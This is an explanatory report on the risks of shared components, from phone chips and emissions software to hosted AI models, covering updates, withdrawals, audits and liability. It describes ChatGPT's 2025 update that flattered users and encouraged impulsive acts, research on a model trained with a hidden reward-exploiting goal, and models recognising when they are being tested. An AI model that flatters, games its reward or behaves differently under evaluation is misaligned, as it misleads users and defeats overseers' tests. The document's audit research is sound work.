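Since Android 10, Google has also been able to send fixes for some parts of the system directly to phones, without waiting for the phone maker or the operator. These direct updates covered 25 components when Acar and colleagues wrote, but they can't repair everything in a chipset. Klischies and colleagues suggest that Google should require chip makers to report all their flaws in its monthly bulletin as a condition of Android certification. Phone owners could then at least check whether a repair was missing.

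### ChatGPT's flattering update

OpenAI can replace the model in ChatGPT for everyone within two days, as it did on 24 and 25 April 2025 with a new version of GPT-4o. The new version flattered users excessively and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Training makes a model more likely to produce answers that score well, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

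OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they did not identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight and released the update.

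The trial with users had the same weakness as the training. If people rate flattering answers highly, collecting ratings from more people won't reveal that flattery is a problem.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed ChatGPT's system prompt that night, which reduced the flattery, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because moving everyone back too quickly could have caused new problems. OpenAI distributed and withdrew the bad update within about five days, less time than most phone makers need to deliver a single repair.

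OpenAI was updating its own app, but a similar change to a hosted model would reach any licensee whose product always uses the newest version. The licensee might also wait longer for a fix. OpenAI's Sunday-night correction changed only ChatGPT's system prompt, so licensees would have needed OpenAI to restore the older model, or a prompt of their own that discouraged flattery.

### Fixed versions and expiring safety tests

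Licensees can often avoid unexpected changes by choosing a fixed version of a model. The developer keeps that version available under its own name or date, and the licensee decides when to move to a newer one. A company that always uses the latest version gets the developer's improvements and mistakes automatically.

Keeping the same model version matters because a safety test applies only to the version tested. Suppose a company that sells a medical chatbot asks it 1,000 typical questions about doses and finds no dangerous answers. The company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such questions would produce one. If the developer then replaces the model with one that gives dangerous answers 2% of the time, the old result no longer applies, even though the company hasn't changed its own software.

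The company can detect a change that large with few questions. If the failure rate is 2%, 150 questions have about a 95% chance of producing at least one dangerous answer. But to show again that the rate is below 0.3%, the company would need another 1,000 questions without a failure. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the model's first year, so a company that adopted every one would have had to repeat its tests about every ten weeks.

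A licensee would also have to know that the model had changed. OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes lacked enough detail. It has promised to announce even small changes and explain known limitations.

A licensee that stays on an old version also keeps its faults. The developer can sometimes protect an old model by improving the filters around it, but this may change what users see even though the model is the same. A licensee therefore has to retest its complete product from time to time, whichever version it uses.

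Developers also eventually retire old versions, because running them ties up computers that newer versions could use. Suppliers usually publish retirement dates in advance. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, a page for companies that rent Anthropic's model through Amazon, lists a launch date of 9 June 2026 and an end date no earlier than 9 June 2027. AWS also promises a "legacy" period of at least six months, which gives customers time to test a replacement and rewrite instructions that suited the old model.

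### Releasing an update in stages

A supplier can limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it to a few customers first, then to more if those customers have no trouble. CrowdStrike adopted this method after sending its faulty file to everyone at once.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the flattering update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The table shows how many users would be harmed if an update with a serious fault reached 1%, 10% or all of them. It compares a fault that harms one user in 10,000 with one that harms one in 10 million.

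| Share of users | People who receive the update | People harmed by the common fault | Chance that the rare fault harms anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 million | 500 | 39% |
| 10% | 50 million | 5,000 | 99% |
| 100% | 500 million | 50,000 | Almost certain |

If OpenAI noticed the common fault at the first stage, it would spare 49,500 people. The rare fault would probably harm nobody at that stage, so OpenAI could easily approve the update, send it to many more people, and only then discover the fault. A few large stages are therefore safer than one small trial followed by a release to everyone.

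Releasing an update in stages helps only if the supplier looks for the right problem and waits long enough for it to appear. OpenAI tried its update on a small group first, and the group's approval encouraged the company to go ahead. A trial lasting a few days would also miss harm that builds up slowly, such as a user's growing dependence on a chatbot.

For licensees, it also matters how the supplier picks the first 1%. Suppose 1,000 companies use a hosted model and the new version is faulty. If the supplier sends a random 1% of all requests to the new version, nearly every company will get some bad answers, but few enough that each may dismiss them as bad luck. If it moves ten whole companies instead, those ten may suffer badly, but they are more likely to notice the fault, and the other 990 keep working normally. The second method is better when companies can stand in for one another, as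 hospitals can when one loses its records system.

Customers can add a stage of their own to a gradual release. GitHub (2026) gradually released Claude Fable 5 in Copilot, its assistant for programmers, and left it off by default for business customers. An administrator had to switch it on, so each company could test the model before its programmers relied on it.

Releasing an update in stages leaves some customers exposed for longer when the update repairs a dangerous flaw. If a supplier updates 1% of its customers on the first day and a total of 10% on the second, 99% remain exposed on the first day and 90% on the second. A supplier may reasonably skip the early stages if attackers are already using the flaw, but an untested emergency repair can itself cause an outage.

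### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Amazon's customers could expect at least a year of access to Fable 5, but they lost it after three days. On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export-control order barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's two most advanced models, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

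According to Anthropic, the government's letter did not specify the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. It replied that the method had uncovered only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

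The withdrawal spread quickly to products built on the models. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice in which Amazon told its cloud customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. GitHub removed Fable 5 from every version of Copilot the same day. In Britain, the member of parliament Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access, according to Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026).

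Most customers had an easy alternative, because the order did not cover Anthropic's other models. Copilot users could pick Claude Opus 4.8 or another model from the same menu. A company could switch almost as easily if its software let it change models with one setting. Switching was harder for a company that had designed its instructions and tests around Fable 5, but few can have done much of that in three days. The same order a year later would probably have been far more disruptive, because many more products would have depended on the model.

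Another model from the same developer is a useful backup only if the problem affects a single model. If the order had covered all of Anthropic's models, customers would have needed another supplier. Even that might not have been enough, since OpenAI's next models faced the same restrictions later in June, according to Evans (2026). To guard against this risk, a company outside the United States would have needed a supplier in another country or a model it could run itself.

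The government relaxed the order in steps. Evans reports that it first let Anthropic restore access for about 100 American companies and government agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing its security concerns (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026). The company had added new safeguards in the meantime, so licensees that had tested the models in early June had reason to test them again.

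The episode showed that a government can stop products around the world with an order to one company. The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic applied the ban to everyone, so American customers lost the models too.

### Open-weight models cannot be recalled

Some companies responded to the withdrawal by looking at open-weight models. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, points out that people who download a model can keep using it whatever its developer or a government decides. Within days of the order, the Chinese developer Knowledge Atlas, also known as Z.ai, released an open-weight model and advertised it as an alternative to models that can suddenly become unavailable.

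It is hard to tell how many customers switched for this reason. Chinese models took the top four places that week on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, but they had already overtaken American models there. They were also much cheaper. DeepSeek charged $3.48 for an amount of output that cost $50 from Fable 5.

A licensee that runs its own copy of a model can keep the same version for as long as it likes. Someone else's update can't invalidate its safety tests, and it can finish testing a replacement before switching. This independence also makes a dangerous fault almost impossible to remove from every copy. The developer can publish a corrected model but can't install it on other people's computers or delete the old one.

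Suppose 10,000 organisations run a faulty open-weight model, and each month a tenth of the remaining users replace it. After a year, about 2,800 would still have the faulty version, and the developer might not know who they were. Car makers struggled to find the owners of cars with Takata airbags, even though they had registration records. Anyone who wanted to misuse the fault would keep the old copy.

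Modified copies are even harder to repair. A licensee that has fine-tuned the original model usually can't just replace it with the corrected one, because it would lose its own changes. It has to fine-tune the corrected model and repeat its tests. Any companies that have built further models on the licensee's version would have to do the same. This helps explain why the chairs of two congressional committees expected removing Chinese models from American products to take years.

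Many companies pay a cloud firm or a service such as OpenRouter for access to open-weight models instead of downloading them. The firm that runs the model can repair or withdraw its copy for all its customers at once, much as Anthropic can with Claude. But a customer that dislikes the change can move to another firm running the original weights, or download them.

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can reduce the risk by offering the model as a hosted service first. The developer still controls the only copy at that stage, so when customers discover a fault, it can make the correction for all of them. Hosting won't reveal every fault, because people who later download the model can change it in ways the service never allowed.

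## What outside inspectors can see in shared technology

When many products contain the same component, an inspector can check part of all of them by examining it once. But the component's owner can also block inspection across all those products by withholding the design, the records or permission to publish.

### One inspection of many cars

Regulators test a car's exhaust on rollers while the car follows a fixed schedule of speeds. One American test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Because the schedule is fixed and public, every manufacturer faces the same test, but a manufacturer can program its cars to recognise it. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of doing this. Its diesel cars met the limit for nitrogen oxides during tests, but on the road some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

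All the Volkswagens in the emissions scandal had the same type of engine computer, made by Bosch. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined hundreds of versions of the computer's software and found that Bosch wrote the code and that car makers adapted it to each model by changing numerical settings.

The researchers learned how the software worked from Bosch documents and software files that car enthusiasts trade online. A function named "acoustic condition" actually checked whether the car might be undergoing a test. It compared the distance the car had travelled with the distance it would have travelled by then in each official test. Once the distance no longer matched any of the tests, the software switched to its settings for normal driving.

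The researchers then wrote a program to look for this function in other versions of the software:

1. It finds every place where the software looks up a value on a stored curve.
2. It picks out pairs of curves that set an upper and a lower limit on the distance travelled by a given time.
3. It compares these limits with the published schedules of official tests.

A close match is hard to explain innocently, because an engine has no ordinary use for the schedule of an emissions test.

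The researchers ran the program on 963 versions of the software for Volkswagen Group cars and got results for 924. Of these, 406 (44%) contained the test-detecting function. In 333 it was set to recognise at least one test, and in the other 73 the settings disabled it. Finding Bosch's code in a car would therefore not prove that the car's maker had cheated. Inspectors of a shared component also have to check how each licensee has set it up.

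The program typically took less than two minutes per version, at least 100 times faster than a test on rollers. Comparing versions also showed how the cheating had developed. In December 2014, when Californian regulators were already investigating, some Passat software began to check whether the driver was turning the steering wheel, which isn't necessary when a car is on rollers.

A fast automatic search finds only the kind of cheating that its designers already know about. The researchers found the cheating in Fiat Chrysler's software by hand, not with the program, in a single version for the Fiat 500X. The cheating relied on a timer, which allowed one schedule for cleaning the car's nitrogen oxide trap only during the first 1,600 seconds after the engine started, about as long as a standard test.

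Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch had created both functions and that the car makers had switched them on. Bosch declined to comment on the study because of pending legal matters, according to BloombergNEF, and had earlier called claims that its employees conspired with Volkswagen "wild and unfounded".

The study measured the extent of a fraud that regulators had already exposed. It also depended on leaked Bosch documents, and the researchers could not be completely certain that all of them were genuine. They did check the documents against the code, and they got much of the software from Volkswagen's website for repair shops. Without the documents, they would have had far more trouble working out what to look for.

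### How an owner can keep inspectors out

An immobiliser prevents a car from starting unless it recognises the key. Three academics found weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, an immobiliser chip used in many brands of car, and planned to present their work at a conference in Washington in August 2013. A legal commentary, *Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft v Garcia* (2013), explains that they first told the owner of the chip's confidential information, but did not talk to Volkswagen until much nearer the conference.

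Volkswagen asked the researchers to leave out the secret codes. They refused, and in June 2013 the High Court in London temporarily barred them from publishing the full paper. The judge, Colin Birss, said he recognised the value of academic free speech but had to weigh it against "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars", according to Associated Press' *Volkswagen stops academics from revealing car hack* (2013). The paper appeared in 2015 with one sentence removed.

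Two specialists at Royal Holloway, University of London, Robert Carolina and Kenneth Paterson, argued that the ruling showed a poor understanding of cryptography, as Communications of the ACM reported. Cryptographers generally hold that a system should stay secure even if everyone knows its design, because secret designs tend to leak and outsiders cannot check them. Volkswagen's practical concern was still reasonable, since it could not quickly replace the chips in cars already on the road. A delay helps owners if manufacturers use it to make repairs, but the injunction did not require repairs. It also kept the details from owners of other makes of car with the same chip.

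A company that runs a hosted service can limit inspection without going to court, because customers see only the records it gives them. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read email that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations, including the US State Department. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, found that the State Department, rather than Microsoft, had detected the break-in.

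State Department staff noticed unusual activity on 15 June. The next day, an alert they had written and named "Big Yellow Taxi" went off several times. It searched a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium service. The alert had produced false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft. By then the hackers had downloaded about 60,000 of the department's emails. Microsoft's own investigation then identified the other 21 organisations, so the department's log helped to protect customers that may not have had one.

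Customers also had to rely on Microsoft to explain what had gone wrong. In September 2023, Microsoft published a probable explanation of how the hackers had obtained the digital key they used. It admitted to the Cyber Safety Review Board in November that this account was inaccurate, but did not correct the public version until March 2024, after the board repeatedly asked about it. The board recommended that all cloud companies provide basic security logs at no extra charge. Microsoft had already promised in July 2023 to give more customers free access to such logs.

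### Certificates that many products rely on

Most buyers cannot inspect a security chip, so they rely on a certificate. The main international scheme is the Common Criteria. A manufacturer describes what its product is supposed to protect, an accredited laboratory tests the product against that description, and a national body issues the certificate. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) reports that 5,394 products had been through this process by November 2023, most at a cost of hundreds of thousands of euros.

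One certificate can build on another. An identity card, for example, contains a chip and the software that runs on it. If the chip is already certified, the card's manufacturer has to show only that the card uses the chip as instructed, and the laboratory does not evaluate the chip's security again. This saves money, but any flaw the first laboratory missed is also present in every certified product that uses the chip.

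Just a dozen components support more than a tenth of all products with Common Criteria certificates. Directly or through other components, 77 other certified products relied on one chip from the German manufacturer Infineon. In 2017, researchers found a serious flaw in a software library on the chip, which sometimes generated digital keys that were much weaker than they should have been. CRoCS's *ROCA*, the discoverers' notice, explains that the flaw had been present in certified devices, including other companies' products, since at least 2012.

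Working out which products had the flaw was difficult. *sec-certs* (2023), by much the same team as *Chain of trust*, describes a tool that automatically linked 16 certificates to the flaw and found 119 more that referred to those 16. A reference does not prove that a product contains the faulty part. But Janovsky and colleagues checked 245 references to widely used components and found that 170 of the products contained the whole component.

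The Estonian government learned only in early September 2017 that the flaw affected its national identity cards, shortly before local elections in which people could use the cards to vote online. A warning from an Austrian company had reached every country in the European Union in June. It named two affected products and the firm that had assembled them, but not Infineon. Estonia's cards used a different Infineon chip with the same library, so nothing in the warning linked them to the flaw.

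Another flaw in Infineon's software became public in September 2024. Roche (2024) estimates in *EUCLEAK* that it had gone unnoticed for 14 years, and reports that about 80 certification evaluations missed it. The paper's summary puts all 80 evaluations at the highest level, but the introduction shows that some were one level lower on a five-level scale of resistance to attack. Exploiting the flaw requires physical access to the device, expensive equipment and technical skill, so Roche advises people to keep using affected security keys, which still protect them better than having none.

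If each of the 80 evaluations had independently had a 10% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it would have been only about one in 4,600. Either each evaluation was very unlikely to find this kind of flaw, or the evaluations were not independent, and both are plausible. Roche believes that nobody had previously shown this type of calculation to be vulnerable in this way, so evaluators may all have left it off their list of things to test. Laboratories can all have the same gap in their knowledge, just as programmers who write separate programs can make the same mistakes.

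Outsiders also have little chance to correct the laboratories under this scheme. Manufacturers pay the laboratories, which creates a conflict of interest, and the tests and results are often confidential, so nobody else can repeat the tests. A manufacturer can also narrow what the certificate covers. One network camera received a certificate on the assumption that no attacker could connect anything to its local network. Ross Anderson, a British security engineer, wrote in *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020) that outside evaluation was supposed to make risks more visible but "ended up acting as a liability shield".

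Certification can also delay repairs, because a significant change to a certified product requires a new evaluation. When Roche's findings appeared, Infineon had already written a fix, but Roche's company, NinjaLab, did not believe it had been certified yet. Heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some products certified by Germany's security agency later had to be recertified.

Certification may still be useful despite these failures. *sec-certs* found that for most types of requirement, products that met stricter ones had fewer and less serious known flaws. This is what one would expect if the inspections helped, though it could partly be because companies that seek strict certificates are more careful anyway.

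It would be better to spend some of the savings from a shared component on inspecting it again. If 77 manufacturers each avoid a €200,000 evaluation of the same chip, they save €15.4 million. A tenth of that would pay for seven more evaluations, which different laboratories could carry out with different methods. Germany and the Netherlands already require a new evaluation of the oldest certificate in a chain every 18 months. Janovsky and colleagues found that 1% of Dutch smartcard certificates broke this rule, compared with 23% of German ones.

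### What inspectors can learn about an AI model

How much an inspector can learn about an AI model depends on what the developer or licensee provides.

| What the inspector has | What it can reveal | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The ability to ask questions | How often the model fails on those questions, and whether it treats groups of people differently | Behaviour that the questions do not trigger, and why the model fails |
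| The weights | What happens inside the model as it answers, and how easily further training removes its safeguards | What was in the training data |
| The training data and records | Where a fault may have come from, and whether the model saw the test questions in training | How the model behaves with a licensee's own instructions |
| The finished product | The combined effect of the model, instructions, documents and filters | Which part caused a failure |

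Asking a model questions is often enough to prove that it has a problem. An inspector who gets a dangerous answer about a medicine can report it without access to the model's weights. Proving that a problem is absent is much harder. If a model gives harmful answers only when a request contains a particular phrase, an inspector who does not know the phrase could ask a million questions without using it.

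Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested the value of internal access in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to have a hidden goal of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers during training. Four teams tried to discover the goal. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, failed. One failure is weak evidence that questions can never be enough. Because the successful teams also had the training data, the experiment does not show that access to the weights alone would have been enough.

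A model may also behave differently during a test, as Volkswagen's cars did. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of tests and real conversations. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Recognising a test makes it possible to cheat, but doesn't show that a model does so. An inspector with internal access could look for signs of this recognition and check whether it affects the model's answers.

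Developers have reason to refuse inspectors internal access, since a stolen copy of the weights could ruin their business. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Casper and colleagues, suggests ways to reduce this risk, such as having inspectors work on the developer's premises or run their tests through software that prevents them from copying the weights.

Without such an arrangement, inspectors depend on what developers publish. Since 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. IBM came top with 95 points out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. The average was 40, down from 58 the year before.

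Part of that fall may come from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators stricter and scored some companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. But scores also dropped at previously scored companies such as Meta, which went from 60 to 31. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025).

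Meta scored low even though anyone could download its Llama models. The weights alone do not show what data the developer used or how people use the model. A high score does not mean a model is safe, because the index measures what companies disclose, not how well their products work.

Some inspectors negotiate access instead, as researchers did to study pymetrics' hiring records, and some new laws will require audits. Test results apply only to the version tested, so auditors of a shared model have to tell licensees which version they tested.

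### Reporting flaws that affect several developers

A person who finds a flaw in one AI model may have found it in several. Developers use similar data and training methods, so a request that gets past one model's safeguards sometimes works on others. But the person who finds the flaw usually has to contact each developer separately and may not know which companies have built products on the model.

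Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose a system for sharing these reports. It has three parts:

- a standard form that describes the flaw, the systems it affects and how to reproduce it;
- reporting programmes at AI developers, with legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules;
- a coordination centre that passes each report to every developer and other organisation that may need to act.

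A similar system could have helped in both hardware cases. The academics who studied the immobiliser told the chip's owner but reached Volkswagen late. The Austrian warning named finished products, but Estonia needed the name of the faulty library. If the warning had used a standard form with fields for the shared component and its version, the Estonian government might have recognised the problem months earlier.

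Legal protection matters because developers' terms often forbid the behaviour that safety tests have to imitate. A researcher who tries to get dangerous instructions from a chatbot can look just like someone who wants to use them, and may lose their account. The protection would cover only researchers who followed the rules, for example by reporting a dangerous flaw privately before publishing it.

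Wider sharing also makes leaks more likely, because if a report goes to 50 companies, any of them could leak it before the others have made repairs. The coordination centre could reduce this risk by telling the developers first and their licensees later. But licensees would then have less time to protect themselves, even though some might be able to act before the developer does, for instance by switching off a feature.

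The centre would also need to know which products use which models. Companies do not always disclose this, so an inspector may have to work it out from how the products behave.

### How to test whether two products share a model

Shared mistakes are a useful clue that two models are related. Matching correct answers are weaker evidence, because any two models that know the capital of France will give the same answer. A difficult question can have several wrong answers, so two models choosing the same one is stronger evidence that they are related.

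In their study of correlated errors, Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the business software company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the 14,042 questions in one test. They gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those roughly 3,100 questions, differing on only about four. When both models were wrong, the average pair in that test agreed 60% of the time. Even two closely related Llama models, one of which Meta had extended to handle images, agreed only 97% of the time.

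Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the Google and Writer models, but coincidence cannot plausibly explain the result. One company might have licensed the other's model, or both might have started from the same one. The test's records might also contain an error, such as one model's answers filed under both names. An inspector would need to retest both models to rule out such an error, and would probably need the companies' records to learn what the connection was.

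Few cases are this clear, so researchers have developed more systematic tests:

| Test | What it needs | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *LLMmap* (Pasquini and colleagues, 2024) | Answers to eight questions | Identified which of 42 model versions an application used more than 95% of the time |
| *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić and colleagues, 2025) | Answers from both models and from unrelated ones | Found 80–90% of the models derived from another; 90–95% of those it flagged really were |
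| *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) | The weights of both models | Correctly identified every related pair among 21 models |

*LLMmap* identifies the model behind an application by sending it questions that different models tend to answer in distinctive ways, then comparing the answers with a stored set from known models. It can recognise a model even when the application adds its own instructions. But someone has to add each new model to the stored set, and an application built on a model that isn't in the set may produce a misleading match.

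Nikolić and colleagues test whether one model derives from another by giving both the same prompts and measuring how often they continue with the same word. The researchers then repeat the measurement with models known to be unrelated. If the first two models agree significantly more often than the unrelated ones do, the researchers conclude that one derives from the other. This method does not require a collection of known fingerprints. The models in the study had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, so the test's error rates may not apply to those models.

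Many of a good test's positive results can be wrong when few products share a model. Suppose an inspector tests 1,000 pairs of products, and 100 of the pairs share a model. The test correctly flags 85 of these and wrongly flags 7 of the other 900, so 92% of the flagged pairs share a model. If only 10 of the 1,000 pairs shared one, the same test would correctly flag eight or nine pairs and wrongly flag about eight, so nearly half of the flagged pairs would be false alarms. An inspector should therefore treat a positive result as a reason to ask the companies for records, especially if there was no other reason to suspect a connection.

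With access to the weights, inspectors can tell much more reliably whether two models are related. Training starts from random numbers, and traces of them remain in the finished model. Two models that started separately have different traces, whereas a fine-tuned model keeps many of the original's. Zhu and colleagues used these traces to check all 210 pairs of their 21 models and did not miss a related pair. The method works well for open-weight models, but for a hosted model the inspector needs the developer's cooperation.

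An inspector may also need to check that a cloud company is running the model it advertises. Gao, Liang and Guestrin did this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) by comparing the answers of hosted Llama models with those of the weights Meta published. Of the 31 services they tested, 11 gave measurably different answers. A company may alter a model for ordinary reasons, such as compressing it to save money, but its customers then cannot rely on safety tests of Meta's original.

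## Who is answerable for a shared component

When a shared component fails, the companies that built it into their products usually have to compensate their own customers. They can try to recover the money from the supplier, but the supply contract often limits them to a small part of it. This gives the supplier less reason to prevent failures.

### Why the maker of the finished product pays first

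A driver hurt by a faulty airbag can sue the car maker, even if another company made the airbag. Most American states hold the seller of a defective product liable for the injuries it causes, even if the seller was careful, and a defective part makes the product defective. The car maker keeps this responsibility even if the part was certified. Under ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, a company that buys certified software is as responsible for it as if its own engineers had written it.

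This gives an injured customer one obvious company to sue and gives that company a reason to choose its suppliers carefully. But choosing carefully offers limited protection against faults the company cannot see. O2, for example, had to answer to millions of customers for an expired certificate that nobody had told it about.

An injured person can sometimes sue the supplier as well. American courts generally allow this if the component was defective or if its supplier substantially helped build it into the product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother continue her lawsuit against Google as the alleged maker of a component. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot from another company, Character.AI, and she alleged that Google had contributed to the underlying technology. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided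 whether Google was liable.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. It makes the maker of a defective component liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and no contract can remove that liability. However, only individuals can claim, mainly for injury, damaged property and lost data. A company that loses business because its AI supplier failed still depends on its contract for compensation.

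### How a liability cap weakens the supplier's incentive

Delta Air Lines estimated its losses from CrowdStrike's faulty update at about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped the company's liability in the single-digit millions. Delta sued, and in May 2025 a judge in Georgia let it pursue a claim of gross negligence, which such caps often do not cover.

Liability caps matter more when a fault harms many customers at once. Suppose a supplier has 1,000 licensees that each pay $100,000 a year, and each contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees. If a serious fault cost each licensee $5 million, the total loss would be $5 billion, but the supplier would owe at most $100 million, or 2% of that loss.

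Suppose the chance of such a fault is 2% a year, and better testing would halve it for $10 million a year. The testing would prevent an average of $50 million in losses a year, but it would reduce the supplier's own expected payments by only $1 million a year. A supplier that considered only its legal liability would therefore not pay for it.

The licensees could pay for the testing themselves. Testing would save each one an average of $49,000 a year in losses it cannot recover, and a price rise of $10,000 each would cover the cost. But a licensee acting alone would have to spend $10 million to save $49,000. Even if they all agreed to pay, they would need a way to check that the supplier had done the testing.

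Suppliers have reasonable arguments for liability caps. Without one, this supplier would face an expected cost of $100 million a year, equal to its entire revenue, and would have to at least double its prices. Unlimited liability also could not be fully collected, because a company with $100 million in revenue cannot pay $5 billion. Takata, for example, went bankrupt in 2017 owing car makers far more than it could pay. Licensees also know their own risks best. A hospital can keep a backup system that a game company may not need, but full compensation would give the hospital less reason to do so.

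### How far reputation makes up for the cap

A supplier also loses customers when its component fails, and a dominant supplier may bear more of the loss than a small one. Suppose a failure makes buyers distrust a whole type of product, and annual sales fall from $1 billion to $900 million. A supplier with 80% of the market loses about $80 million, while one with 5% loses about $5 million and its competitors bear the rest. The dominant supplier therefore has more reason to protect the product's reputation. It can also spread the cost of testing over more sales.

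Customers who have no alternative can't punish a supplier by leaving. CrowdStrike's share price fell by more than a third in the weeks after its outage. But the company told investors that autumn that it had kept about 97% of its subscription revenue from existing customers, and its shares passed their pre-outage price within a year. The outage might have cost CrowdStrike much more if customers could have switched easily.

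In the example above, a fault would have to cost the supplier $1 billion, or ten years' revenue, before the testing paid for itself. Damage to its reputation could raise the loss that high only if the failure threatened the supplier's survival. Reputation also gives the supplier no reason to prevent faults that nobody traces to it, which is a particular problem when customers don't know whose component they are using.

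### What AI developers promise business customers

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits and other indirect losses. A company that pays $20,000 a year and loses $1 million in sales because of a faulty model might therefore recover nothing. Anthropic supplies the model's answers "as is", and customers have to judge whether the answers are suitable and warn their own users to check factual claims. Anthropic also accepts no liability for losses when it suspends a service under the terms, for example because the law forbids providing it.

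The main exception to the cap is an indemnity for intellectual property claims. If someone sues a paying customer, claiming that Claude's training data or answers infringed a copyright, Anthropic will defend the customer and pay any damages the court awards. The indemnity does not cover claims that arise from the customer changing the answers or combining them with another company's technology.

A May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement has a similar 12-month cap, with exceptions for gross negligence and deliberate misconduct. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a machine-written summary of the contract, also lists the cap. OpenAI promises that its services will essentially match their documentation, and customers can ask once a year for an independent auditor's report on its security.

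OpenAI's agreement shifts more risk to companies that build products than Anthropic's does. These companies must cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim related to their application. If a patient sued OpenAI over a clinic's chatbot, the clinic might have to pay for OpenAI's defence as well as its own. Anthropic requires this protection only for claims about data the customer supplied or about uses that broke Anthropic's rules.

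Both developers accept responsibility for copyright, probably because customers cannot inspect the training data and would hesitate to buy without protection. Customers cannot inspect a model for latent defects either, but the standard terms mostly leave that risk with them. Large customers may negotiate better terms.

An indemnity can also encourage a safety practice. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the company's copyright indemnity lapses if the customer disabled, ignored or did not use the relevant filters and safety features. A licensee that switches off a filter to get fewer refusals may also lose its legal protection.

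Disputes under both contracts go to arbitration, a private alternative to court, and Anthropic's customers also give up the right to bring a class action. If one bad update harmed 10,000 customers, each would have to bring its own case to recover at most a year's fees, so few would do it. These terms do not bind an injured member of the public who never accepted them. California law, which governs Anthropic's contracts with most customers outside Europe, also does not let a company cap its liability for deliberate harm.

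### Insurance when many clients lose at once

A licensee can insure itself against losses it cannot recover from its supplier. Insurance works best when clients' losses are independent. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in any year. It will pay an average of $10 million a year, and if the losses are independent, its payouts will exceed $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all the clients rely on one AI model and always fail together, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. With premiums of $15 million a year, it would need 67 years to collect that much.

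Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that insurers could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a developer's mistake that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. The CrowdStrike outage was a smaller example. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated that it cost the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10 to 20% of this.

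Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley introduced what it calls an "absolute" exclusion for policies covering directors, professional mistakes and the management of employee benefit plans. Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* explains that such exclusions can apply to any product that incorporates AI and to anything a chatbot tells a customer. They could therefore leave a licensee uninsured for a fault in a model it did not make.

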